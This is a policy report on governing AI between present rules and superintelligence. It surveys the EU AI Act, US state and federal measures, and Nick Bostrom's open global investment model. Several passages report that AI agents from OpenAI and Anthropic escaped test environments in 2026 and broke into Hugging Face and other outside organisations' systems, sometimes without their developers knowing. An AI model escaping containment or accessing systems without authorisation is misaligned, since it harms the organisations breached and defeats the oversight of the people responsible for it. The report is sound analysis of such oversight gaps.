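# Intermediate AI governance: institutions and policies for the period between today's rules and superintelligence

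## Present AI rules and what they leave undecided

Intermediate AI governance means the institutions and policies intended for the period between present AI rules and full superintelligence. "Present rules" here means the laws, standards and voluntary commitments in force or adopted at the end of 2026. Long-run governance, which comes after this period, is the lasting political and legal order of a world with superintelligence, and nobody yet knows how to design it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea of an intermediate stage most clearly in a 2025 working paper. Intermediate governance is part of a wider field, which the literature review *Advanced AI Governance* defines as the study and shaping of the norms, laws and institutions that affect AI, to help the world choose what role advanced AI will have and get through the transition.

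### Basic terms

The same review lists a dozen names for advanced AI, many of them overlapping. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to profoundly change the economy, the labour market and national security if fully deployed. Because this definition is based on effects rather than skill, a system could meet it and still be worse than people at many things. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in practically every intellectual field.

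An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. If a system can do the work of an AI researcher, its developer can run many copies at once to help build a better system, which then does the next round of research faster. The rounds may keep getting shorter, or they may stall because research must wait for things that extra researchers cannot supply, such as computing power or the results of long experiments. How much time would pass between AGI and superintelligence depends largely on which happens.

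American politics has made the term "superintelligence" harder to use. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026), so the phrase in a federal document may refer to an ordinary chatbot. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the same month, sets a much lower bar for superintelligence than the definition above. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). AI agents had already gained such unauthorised access in July.

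Rules, institutions and regimes are also worth distinguishing. A rule is a requirement or prohibition, such as a duty to report a serious incident. An institution is a lasting body or arrangement through which people make and carry out decisions, such as the office that receives the report and can ask further questions. A regime is the whole set of rules, institutions and shared expectations that governs a field. A legislature can pass a rule in a day even if no institution is able to apply it, and a country can have several rules and institutions that don't form a coherent regime.

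### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most developed binding law considered here. It places one set of duties on the makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and another on companies that supply or use "high-risk" systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing.

Makers of new general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the European Commission has had the power to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm WSGR, the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

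The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the EU AI Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), legislators said they did this because technical standards had arrived late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The Omnibus also added a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

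The AI Office used its new powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. As of mid-October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

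In the United States, Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, a gap that Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still recorded on 2 December. Federal policy on frontier models, the most capable of their time, is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June set up a review before release that developers may choose to join, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes. On 29 September executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of control:

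- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, to which the team and the auditor report.

According to Crowell & Moring, the accord states only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* adds that the accord appears to have no legal force, and that nothing published by early October gave the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, any role in enforcing it.

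Binding AI rules in the United States come from the states. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register since November, according to WXXI News in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Recent state laws generally require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety audits, and California's 2026 laws create a process for validating auditors.

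Since October, the politics have changed more than the law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the summer and would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. None of this is law yet, and divided government makes it hard to predict what will pass.

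### What the rules take for granted

All of these measures assume that officials can identify the developer. The EU's duties fall on the "provider" of a model, New York keeps a register, and the accord applies to six companies, to the extent that it is binding at all. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The assumption is fair for 2026, because few organisations can afford the largest training runs. It would be less reliable if a government took over a project or ran one in secret, or if cheaper methods let a smaller group reach the same capability below the threshold.

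Officials may also know who a developer is without knowing what its systems are doing. In July OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that companies had reported incidents as the law requires but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that the Commission had learnt of some cases from the press. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), complains that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare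 about themselves, and argues that the EU should be able to check claims about computing use and test results.

The July incidents also showed how much of the AI Act depends on a product release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model enters the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Both companies' agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers therefore argue the incidents fall outside the Act. In a statement printed in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing but said they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

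That reading might not survive a legal challenge, and even if it does, the law would apply only after containment has failed. A developer could keep its best model in-house and use it to design the next one, without releasing anything or letting anything escape. An intelligence explosion would most plausibly begin in this setting, where the AI Office's power to have a model withdrawn from the market is of little use because the model was never on the market. The White House accord does cover training, but nobody can enforce it. Some American legislators have noticed the gap. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would extend to a developer's internal use of a model, and Trahan's revision would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models.

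Oversight also takes time. An audit takes months, and before it can start somebody has to write the standard, train the auditor and decide who may see what. The Commission's enforcement team began work with 38 people, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July. According to Virkkunen, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic its specific questions about the incidents in early November, nearly four months later, while it was still analysing the answers to its earlier requests. That is a normal pace for regulation, where officials usually start with questions, and it may be fast enough if AI improves gradually. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, expects faster change. He said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" when he objected to a proposed three-year ban on state rules.

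### What the rules leave open

None of the measures above settles who owns and controls the project that first builds AGI. The accord comes closest with its board committee, but that committee does not determine who the shareholders are. A rival company, a government or a foreign fund could buy a large stake in a developer without changing the developer's safety duties under the AI Act. Ordinary company law and foreign investment screening would still apply, but legislators did not write either with AGI in mind.

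The rules also don't settle who may stop such a project. The AI Office can act against a model on the European market but has no evident means of halting a training run in California. During 2026 the companies themselves decided when to pause. Pending bills would give that decision to officials. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Both officials are members of the president's cabinet, in an administration that has ruled out federal AI regulation and whose task force exists to keep America in the lead, so they might not want to use these powers.

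A government that fears another country's project has reason to speed up its own, unless someone can credibly offer it inspection, a share in the benefits, or an assurance about how the winner will behave. The European and American rules described here contain no such offer. The EU has renewed its push for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, hoping the midterm results will make Washington more willing. The open letter to EU leaders backs a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. Both were still proposals in late November.

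Finally, no present rule determines who decides whether to go on from AGI to superintelligence, how fast, and under what political order. The Sanders–Casar bill bears on this question because it would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. That condition for resuming work would apply only in the United States, and other countries would have no say in whether it was the right one.

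### How long the interval may last

Nobody knows how much time there is to answer these questions. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about fifteen months after the period described here ends. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments).

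The two dates conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's date is a target, set by a company with a commercial interest in sounding close to success, and an automated AI researcher need not be able to do the work of a lawyer or an accountant. The Institute uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This report's definition requires only that AI do most intellectual work at about human level, so AGI in this sense would come earlier on any given path.

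The Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Its experts gave a median chance of 80 percent that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent, though medians across a panel do not multiply exactly) and an unconditional median later than 2050.

Whether both forecasts can be right depends on whether automated research leads to an intelligence explosion. If an automated researcher appears in 2028 and speeds up AI research as much as some expect, a date of 2050 for AGI is far too late. If research keeps running into bottlenecks that more researchers cannot remove, OpenAI could hit its target and the experts could still be right. Evidence available by the end of 2026 does not settle the question, which matters a great deal to anyone planning an institution. More than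 two years passed between the EU's adoption of the AI Act and the AI Office's first formal request. If legislators agreed on a new body in December 2026 and it took equally long, it would make its first formal request in early 2029, nearly a year after OpenAI's date and about two decades before the experts' date.

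## Bostrom's case for governing an intermediate stage

Planners can look for an arrangement that would work tolerably well in the meantime even if they don't know whether AGI is two years away or twenty. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes one called open global investment (OGI). Companies would build AGI, investors anywhere in the world could buy shares in them, and the government of the developer's home country (the host government) would regulate them. Bostrom spends most of the paper defending this model. He discusses the broader idea, that the period before superintelligence needs its own arrangement, in two paragraphs near the end.

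### What Bostrom says about the stage

Bostrom says it is very difficult to imagine good governance in a fully post-AGI world in any detail. He offers OGI mainly for the stage "between where we are now and the emergence of full-fledged superintelligence". After that, people may have to rethink governance from the ground up. He hopes the situation will be easier to understand by then, and superintelligent AI may be able to advise whoever is in charge. The interim arrangement would still matter, because it could reduce conflict along the way and would set the starting conditions for whatever came next.

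Bostrom doesn't say exactly when the intermediate stage begins, how anyone would recognise its end, or how one arrangement would replace another.

A revised version of the paper, published in August 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, left the passage unchanged. In the comments, Bostrom repeated that OGI is for a near-term or intermediary stage. When a reader asked whether the model would suit China, where investors have weaker legal protection, he said he was very uncertain about the politics of AI and expected people to find their way "one tentative step at a time" without a fixed plan. That remark may be the clearest expression of the intermediate approach, since it doesn't depend on any particular model of ownership. In a 2026 interview with Gulan Media, he repeated the case for letting American and Chinese investors buy into each other's AI companies, and warned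 that regions with little say over AI could end up depending on the altruism of foreign powers.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comes closer to extending the idea. He asks when a launch of superintelligence would be best for people alive today, and divides the wait into the time until AGI is technically ready and any deliberate delay before it is deployed at scale. Under many of the assumptions he tries, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause, often for some months or a few years. This gives the intermediate stage a distinct final period that it lacked in 2025, a short and unusually valuable one in which a finished system exists but nobody has deployed it.

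These calculations concern how long the stage should last more than who should run it. They also leave out future generations. In his preamble to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left that analysis for later work, which might never get done, and that nobody should settle on a timeline without it.

### The argument step by step

Bostrom makes each of the four claims below in the 2025 paper but does not combine them in this form. The conclusion is a reconstruction that generalises from his defence of OGI.

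1. Nobody can now describe in detail how to govern a world of superintelligence and digital minds well.
2. Ordinary rule-making will be too slow if AI progress accelerates sharply.
3. Later decision-makers will know more, and may have AI advisers.
4. The interim arrangement affects how peacefully the world reaches superintelligence, and on what terms.

People should therefore choose an interim arrangement and judge it by whether it keeps working under strain, whether the actors it depends on have their own reasons to support it, and how soon it can start.

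The two claims about knowledge are reasons to postpone designing a lasting order. The claim about starting conditions is a reason to make some decisions sooner, and the claim about speed is a reason not to rely only on legislatures and regulators in the meantime.

### How much anyone can say about the long run

Bostrom imagines a world where humans and animals live alongside digital minds that differ enormously in ability, goals, organisation and moral status. Familiar institutions would quickly run into trouble there. Democracies, for example, give each adult one vote. If a digital mind could copy itself a thousand times in an afternoon and each copy could vote, whoever could pay for the most computers would win elections. Denying copies the vote would solve that problem, but it might also disenfranchise most of the minds in existence. Nobody has worked out an answer, and many other institutions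 would face problems too.

The same example shows that people can rule some things out long before they can design a replacement. Whatever the right voting system is, it won't let the rich manufacture voters. It also seems safe to say now that no person or group should acquire power that nobody else could ever take away.

Bostrom relies on constraints like these himself. He names existential catastrophe and extreme concentrations of power as special dangers of transformative AI, and one advantage he sees in OGI is that it may make such a concentration less likely than a nationalised project would. He could not make that comparison without knowing something about the long run.

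His claim is therefore best read as he wrote it, as a claim about concrete detail, and in that form it is plausible. A stronger claim, that nobody can say anything useful about the long run, would undermine the rest of the argument, because planners could not then tell good starting conditions from bad ones.

### The gap in speed

Drafting, vetting and adopting a rule takes time. Bostrom argues that any governance model that relies entirely on this process will fall behind in a "fast takeoff", in which AI passes quickly through the human range and far beyond it. Suppose a rule takes two years from first draft to first use. If AI systems change substantially once a year, the rule will first apply to systems two generations newer than the ones its drafters studied. If they change every three months, the gap will be eight generations. During an intelligence explosion, the time between generations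 could keep shrinking, while the drafting time would stay the same unless officials found ways to speed up too.

Bostrom thinks that regulation is often the wrong instrument for some decisions about AGI, because they will be unique, speculative or highly technical, so faster legislatures would solve only part of the problem. He compares these decisions to those in a military campaign, which depends on field commanders who use their judgement as circumstances change. The faster AI advances, the more the outcome will depend on the values and competence of the people in key positions.

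For effective oversight under these conditions, he says, OGI may need an unusually close link between the company and its host government. The lightest version would be regular meetings with a task force of technical experts and senior officials, which the president might join when the stakes are high. A stronger version would put government representatives inside the company or create a board to oversee it continuously. The strongest version would be a public-private partnership. The more involved the government became, the more reassurance shareholders would need that it wouldn't take their property.

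The claim about speed is conditional, and Bostrom presents it that way. If AI improves gradually, regulators may keep up well enough.

A slow process can also create a power that officials can use quickly. Congress might spend a year on the emergency clause of the FRONTIER Act, but the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend a model in a day. Field commanders also work under orders, rules of engagement and laws of war that others wrote beforehand. The speed gap is a strong reason not to rely on writing detailed rules during a fast transition. It is a much weaker reason against settling in advance who may decide, on what evidence, and who may overrule them, and if anything it makes those questions more urgent.

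Company law can also be too slow. Shareholders in a listed company usually vote once a year, so in a transition that took a few months, a foreign investor might not get to vote before the decisions that mattered. Bostrom suggests that an AGI company's board could meet more often than most boards do, but this would help the directors more than the investors. He presents wide ownership and control as a main attraction of OGI, but in a fast takeoff much of the control would pass to a few executives and officials. Investors would keep their financial stake, which may still be enough to discourage conflict.

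### Waiting for better knowledge

Bostrom says only that matters will "hopefully" be clearer later. In his 2026 paper, he gives a reason to expect this for technical safety. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker precursors without knowing which design will matter. Once the real system exists, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom's model therefore assumes very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then about a year of slower but still fast progress, then several years at roughly the pre-AGI pace, and finally very slow progress. Nobody can measure these rates or durations yet.

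He also models safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe, so very dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly. If that risk stayed fixed between tests (in his model it falls as safety work continues), a system with an 80 percent risk would pass four tests in a row about once in 600 attempts. A system with a 20 percent risk would pass all four 41 percent of the time, and one with a 10 percent risk 66 percent of the time. Four passes would therefore almost rule out an 80 percent risk, but would do little to distinguish a 20 percent risk from a 10 percent one. Bostrom acknowledges this limit, noting that the tests can separate clearly terrible systems from those that aren't obviously terrible.

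In this model, the best plan is to launch sooner when tests go well and wait when they don't, which no fixed launch date can match. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. Interim institutions must therefore give somebody the authority to hold back a finished system, and a way to use that authority without handing the lead to a less careful competitor. Otherwise, test results won't affect the decision to launch.

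A series of tests that find no problems may show that an AI system is fairly safe, but it cannot show who should own the system or what people owe digital minds. People may learn about these political questions from experience during the intermediate stage, for instance by seeing whether governments keep their promises to foreign investors. This learning is slow, and a fast takeoff would leave little time for it.

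Bostrom's hope for AI advisers has a timing problem too. Superintelligent advisers will arrive only after people have decided whether to build superintelligence, how carefully, and under whose control. Less capable systems could advise earlier, but their advice would be trustworthy only if developers had aligned them well, and their owners might shape it to suit themselves. AI advisers may help design a lasting order, but planners should not count on them for decisions during the intermediate stage.

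### No interim arrangement is neutral

The interim arrangement will almost certainly shape what follows. Under OGI, whoever holds shares when AGI arrives would have a claim on profits that could be enormous, and perhaps a vote on how the company uses its power. A national project would leave control with one government. Leaving things alone would favour the people who already own the leading companies.

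One reader on LessWrong, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, objected that OGI would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who, in his view, had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against retroactively confiscating what people earned under the existing rules. Governments could still redistribute some of the gains, he said, for example through an extra 10 percent tax on incomes above a trillion dollars, but tax rates close to 100 percent would be incompatible with the model. This position is reasonable, but it is a substantive view about who may keep what after AGI, so Bostrom has not left the long-run terms entirely to later decision-makers.

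The better the protections work, the greater the difficulty. Bostrom wants expropriation to be as difficult and costly as the law can make it, and suggests overseas holding companies, treaty commitments and data centres spread across several countries. These measures would obstruct a government that panicked and tried to seize a company, but they would equally obstruct one that had learned a great deal since and concluded, for good reasons, that control of AGI had to be transferred.

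### How to judge an interim arrangement

Bostrom sets these tests because he expects institutions to come under great strain as an intelligence explosion approaches. Besides governing well if everyone obeys it, a structure must keep its integrity as the stakes rise. It must also be incentive-compatible, meaning that the actors whose support it needs have their own reasons to adopt and keep it.

The revised paper illustrates robustness with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Roosevelt and Churchill signed agreements in 1943 and 1944 that included a promise of full cooperation on atomic energy after the war. In 1946, after the bomb had been built, Congress passed the McMahon Act and cut Britain off from the technology it had helped to develop. The promise failed when Britain most needed it. Bostrom thinks property rights may hold better than such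 agreements, because the American constitution protects them and foreign shareholders can go to court. He concedes that no legal framework can withstand every political force.

Bostrom wants powerful people to own shares in AGI companies for reasons of incentive compatibility. A senator or foreign minister with money in an AGI company has a personal reason to oppose its seizure. A project run by the United Nations might be more inclusive, but he doubts that current power-holders and funders would want it.

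Speed of adoption matters because superintelligence may arrive soon. Bostrom says that OGI can start immediately, while an international agency with serious powers could take years or decades to build. Modest steps can start immediately, such as a company's decision to list its shares on a stock exchange. The full model would take longer because it requires binding promises from the host government not to nationalise the company or force foreign investors to sell.

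An arrangement could pass all these tests and still be bad. For example, a race between a few closely held companies already exists, suits many powerful people and is protected by company law. Bostrom uses the tests in addition to judging whether an arrangement is satisfactory, and anyone who applies his argument to other proposals should do the same.

His premises also support judging an arrangement by how easily later decision-makers could revise it, a test he doesn't list. If they will know more, an arrangement they can't change wastes their knowledge. Robustness partly conflicts with ease of revision. As Bostrom notes, the Fifth Amendment to the American constitution requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property. It doesn't forbid the taking. An interim arrangement could likewise firmly protect the value of investors' shares while leaving control of the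 company open to lawful change. This would be less reassuring to investors who bought shares mainly for influence than to those who wanted the money.

### Realistic alternatives and the status quo

Bostrom acknowledges that under OGI a rival state such as China might still pursue its own AGI, even if it held a large stake in American companies. He replies that China would have a stronger motive to do so if the United States ran a national project or if AGI belonged to a privately held firm. He argues that OGI should be compared with models that have some realistic prospect of adoption, not with a world of perfect friendship. In his view, people should stay open to the ideal option while developing second-best options in case the ideal proves unattainable. He responds similarly to a worry about fairness, arguing that people in poor countries would have very little influence under OGI but plausibly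 even less under most realistic alternatives.

"Second-best" in this argument means a fallback. The 2026 paper has a section named after a more specific idea, the economic theory that when one condition for the best outcome is out of reach, moving closer to the ideal in other respects can make matters worse. Bostrom worries there that an attempt to bring about the ideal delay might go wrong because nobody fully controls the timing of AGI. A pause could drive work towards less scrupulous developers, or a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban.

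The same caution applies to OGI. Adopting only part of the model might be worse than adopting none of it, even if adopting all of it would be an improvement. For example, if foreign governments bought large stakes but Washington never credibly promised to respect them, a later seizure could leave those governments angrier than if they had never invested.

Comparing only realistic options makes sense, because nobody can choose an unavailable one, but it tends to favour the status quo. What counts as realistic depends largely on what today's powerful actors will accept, and a company that would lose from an international project can make that project less realistic by opposing it. Bostrom himself, in his preamble to the revised paper, calls OGI "basically the status quo", or more precisely a model that the status quo partly approximates. He also says that he doesn't hold it with great conviction,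 and that he developed it so that people could compare it with other options.

Judgements about what is realistic also go out of date. In 2025 Bostrom thought it very unlikely that the United States, China and other leading countries would all close their domestic projects in favour of a joint one. It may still be very unlikely, but by late 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside organisations, the EU was pressing for a global agreement and members of Congress had introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development. Bostrom suggests that anyone who imagines a world cooperative enough for a joint project should ask whether OGI would also work better in that world. He grants that it might not, since states may be more willing to give up their own projects for a shared one than for an American company.

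Bostrom does not always hold OGI to the standard he sets for the alternatives. Some of the benefits he describes belong to its ideal form, in which hostile powers may buy voting shares and the American government gives up part of its power over a technology vital to national security. This ideal form is not obviously more realistic than some of the international projects he doubts. He could answer that partial steps still help. He also says that the share of profits and the votes the basic model would offer America's rivals are certainly not enough at present to make them abandon their own efforts, though they might slightly reduce the urgency or scale of those efforts.

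His list of alternatives also leaves out a halt to AGI development. When a reader pressed him on this, Bostrom said that the paper doesn't address whether building AGI is desirable, and that OGI would presumably be the wrong model for someone who wants to stop it completely. He added that he thinks AI is more likely to be aligned than shut down. For readers who think a shutdown is more likely, his comparison omits the option they care about most.

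It would be better to weigh each option by its chance of adoption than to discard the unlikely ones. Suppose a modest plan has an 80 percent chance of adoption and would be worth 1 unit of benefit, while an ambitious plan has a 5 percent chance and would be worth 10. If people can try only one, the modest plan is better, with an expected value of 0.8 against 0.5. But if they can try the ambitious plan first and fall back on the modest one, the expected value is 0.5 plus 95 percent of 0.8, or 1.26. If a failed attempt would use up the time or goodwill that the modest plan needs, they should start with the modest plan.

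Bostrom's account allows for both. He says an AGI company could begin under ordinary corporate law, and governments could add a treaty if one became politically feasible. Whether that order works depends on how starting with a company affects the chances of a treaty. Shareholders might welcome a treaty that made their property more secure, but they would have good reason to oppose one that closed the company or transferred control to an international body.

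## What counts as an intermediate institution or policy

A plan that begins with a company and later adds a treaty combines very different arrangements. Some are close to today's rules, and others might become permanent. Deciding which ones count as intermediate is hard because the word can refer to a date, to the capability of AI systems, or to an arrangement's function as a bridge to something else.

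### Date, capability and function

One definition goes by date and counts an arrangement as intermediate if it operates within a certain span of years, say from 2027 to 2035. Officials find this easy to work with because budgets and laws run on dates, but forecasts for AGI differ by decades. If OpenAI met its 2028 target and an intelligence explosion followed, a body that closed in 2035 would operate mostly in conditions its founders had not planned for. If AGI came in 2050, the same body would close fifteen years too early.

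Intermediate institutions and policies can be defined by capability, as those that deal with AI systems more capable than today's but short of superintelligence. This definition is based on the change that makes present rules inadequate. The drawback is that someone has to measure capability, and AI may surpass people in mathematics long before it can run a hospital. The intermediate stage could therefore end gradually, over several years.

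An arrangement is intermediate by function if its job is to get people safely from one order to another. A caretaker government, for example, is temporary because of its purpose, regardless of when it governs. An arrangement for very powerful AI would not be intermediate in this sense if its founders wanted it to be permanent.

Bostrom's text mainly supports defining the intermediate period by capability rather than by date. He writes of an intermediate stage "of development" that ends when full-fledged superintelligence emerges, whenever that is. Only the start is tied to a date, because "where we are now" meant mid-2025.

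Bostrom's paper names superintelligence as the endpoint, but in a comment on the LessWrong version he says the model is not primarily for a "post-AGI world", which suggests that the stage ends at AGI. The difference would hardly matter if superintelligence followed AGI within months, but if ten years passed between them, ending the stage at AGI would leave out the years for which present rules are least prepared. Superintelligence is therefore the better endpoint.

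The functional meaning also has some support. Bostrom hopes OGI will reduce conflict on the way to superintelligence and improve the starting conditions for what follows. But he gives these as reasons the model matters in the longer term, not as part of what "intermediate" means.

### Four tests

Bostrom gives no checklist for deciding what belongs to the intermediate stage. The four tests below are this report's own attempt at one, and none of the writers discussed here has endorsed them.

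1. Target: the arrangement deals with AI systems more capable than those of late 2026 but short of superintelligence.
2. Replacement: its makers expect something else to take its place.
3. Feasibility: existing states, companies and courts can run it.
4. Influence: it affects who will make later decisions about AI.

The target test comes from the capability meaning, and the replacement and influence tests come from the functional meaning. The feasibility test reflects Bostrom's preference for established property law over a new scheme for AGI, and his worry that there may not be time to build anything elaborate. No test is about dates, although setting a closing date is one way to plan for replacement.

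OGI passes the tests for target, feasibility and influence, but does less well on replacement. Bostrom expects "further reforms" once superintelligence exists, but nothing in the model would trigger them, and he wants ownership of the company to be very hard to disturb. The replacement test can't be a strict requirement if the leading example of an intermediate arrangement only partly passes it.

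Passing is also no sign of merit. An agency whose founders used it to choose their own successors would do very well on influence.

### Six hard cases

| Arrangement | Target | Replacement | Feasibility | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to label chatbots | No | No | Yes | Hardly any |
| EU compute threshold | Partly | Partly | Yes | A little |
| National AI safety institute | Yes, if it tests for future capabilities | Usually not | Yes | Only if somebody acts on its findings |
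| Chip inspectorate | Yes | Depends on its founding law | At home yes, abroad uncertain | Strong |
| Ten-year moratorium on more capable AI | Yes | Yes, but only by date | At home yes, abroad uncertain | Strong |
| World government | No | No | No | Total |

The labelling duty is the easiest to classify. It belongs with present rules because it deals with a present problem and nobody expects a successor to it. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) mentions one such law, California's B.O.T. Law, which requires AI systems to identify themselves, among the measures that followed public concern about existing AI.

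The EU's threshold is harder to classify. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of the figure in the FRONTIER Act. Only a few of the largest models had reached that level when legislators agreed on it. They let the Commission change the number, so they expected it to need revision, but they didn't expect the system itself to end. The threshold is mainly a rule for the present, but it also helps officials learn who is building the most capable models, and a later institution could use that knowledge even after the number had become useless.

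A national AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models, counts as intermediate if it looks for early signs that models can automate AI research, because that work prepares for the next stage. An institute that only checks whether current chatbots give biased answers is doing present work and doesn't count.

A chip inspectorate would check where advanced AI chips are and whether their owners use them as declared. A state could run one at home under ordinary law, but inspecting a rival's data centres would require an agreement between governments. The inspectorate would have strong influence because people with access to its records could discover a secret project in time to stop it. Its founding law would determine whether it was temporary, and governments might find it just as useful after the transition.

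"Ten-year moratorium" can refer to two nearly opposite policies. One is a proposed US ban on state AI laws, which was defeated in 2025. It had an end date, but it doesn't count as an intermediate policy because it would have restrained legislatures rather than AI. The other is a ban on training more capable AI, which does count, since forbidding such systems is one way to govern them. But if nobody used the ten years to design a replacement, that ban would lapse with nothing to follow it, perhaps when developers were best placed to move fast.

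A world government doesn't meet the target criterion because it would govern superintelligence and nearly everything else. It also doesn't meet the feasibility criterion, since existing states would have to create a power above themselves. But a world government could grow out of something much more modest. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first AGI project turns into a world government. It tentatively concludes that a government-led project would then be more desirable than a private one, because corporate governance was not designed or tested for political power. A chief executive with AGI might outwit the board, collude with it, or stop obeying it.

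This possibility is awkward for OGI, which relies on a company. It also limits any classification, because the tests sort arrangements by their design. An AGI company that was clearly intermediate in its first year could become the permanent order by its third without anyone having chosen this.

### Long-run governance and the vector field

Bostrom had worked on longer-run governance well before he proposed OGI. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) ask what good governance would require if superintelligence were coming this century. They assume its arrival and don't argue that it is likely. They look for policy changes that people with many different values would have reason to make under the new conditions, without choosing a moral theory or political ideology.

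They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. Each point is a political starting position, and its arrow shows the direction in which the prospect of superintelligence should shift the views of someone who starts there. In their notation, a person who now gives economic equality an emphasis of *X* should, in special circumstances *Y*, give it an emphasis of *f_Y(X)*.

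Suppose one person rates the importance of equality at 2 out of 10 and another rates it at 7. If *f_Y* simply adds 1, they should move to 3 and 8. They disagree as much as before, but both now want more equality. The function can also be more complicated, for example if AI makes some kinds of inequality irrelevant and others more serious.

The method works only if the arrows form a pattern. If superintelligence had an unrelated implication for every ideology, *f_Y* would be just a lookup table. Bostrom and colleagues also require that a recommendation still make sense when everyone adopts it. If AI gave each of two rivals more reason to attack the other, "attack each other more" would fit a pattern, but neither would want both to follow it.

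They sort their results, which they call desiderata (desirable features), into four groups.

Efficiency concerns how large the total benefits are. It covers fast progress towards safe superintelligence, good safety techniques, and avoiding chaos. It also covers "conditional stabilization", the ability to take drastic action in time if the world were heading for a catastrophic failure of coordination. One possible danger is a weapon that could destroy humanity and that becomes cheap and easy to build once invented.

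Allocation concerns who gets what. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would still bear her share of the risk from superintelligence, so fairness requires that she also share in the benefits. Another goal is a guaranteed minimum for everyone. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 percent of it would be enough to give every person $40,000 a year. In a world that rich, ensuring that the powerful aren't completely selfish would matter more than making them very generous. Continuity is also an allocation goal, because a sudden transition could concentrate wealth and power or reshuffle them at random.

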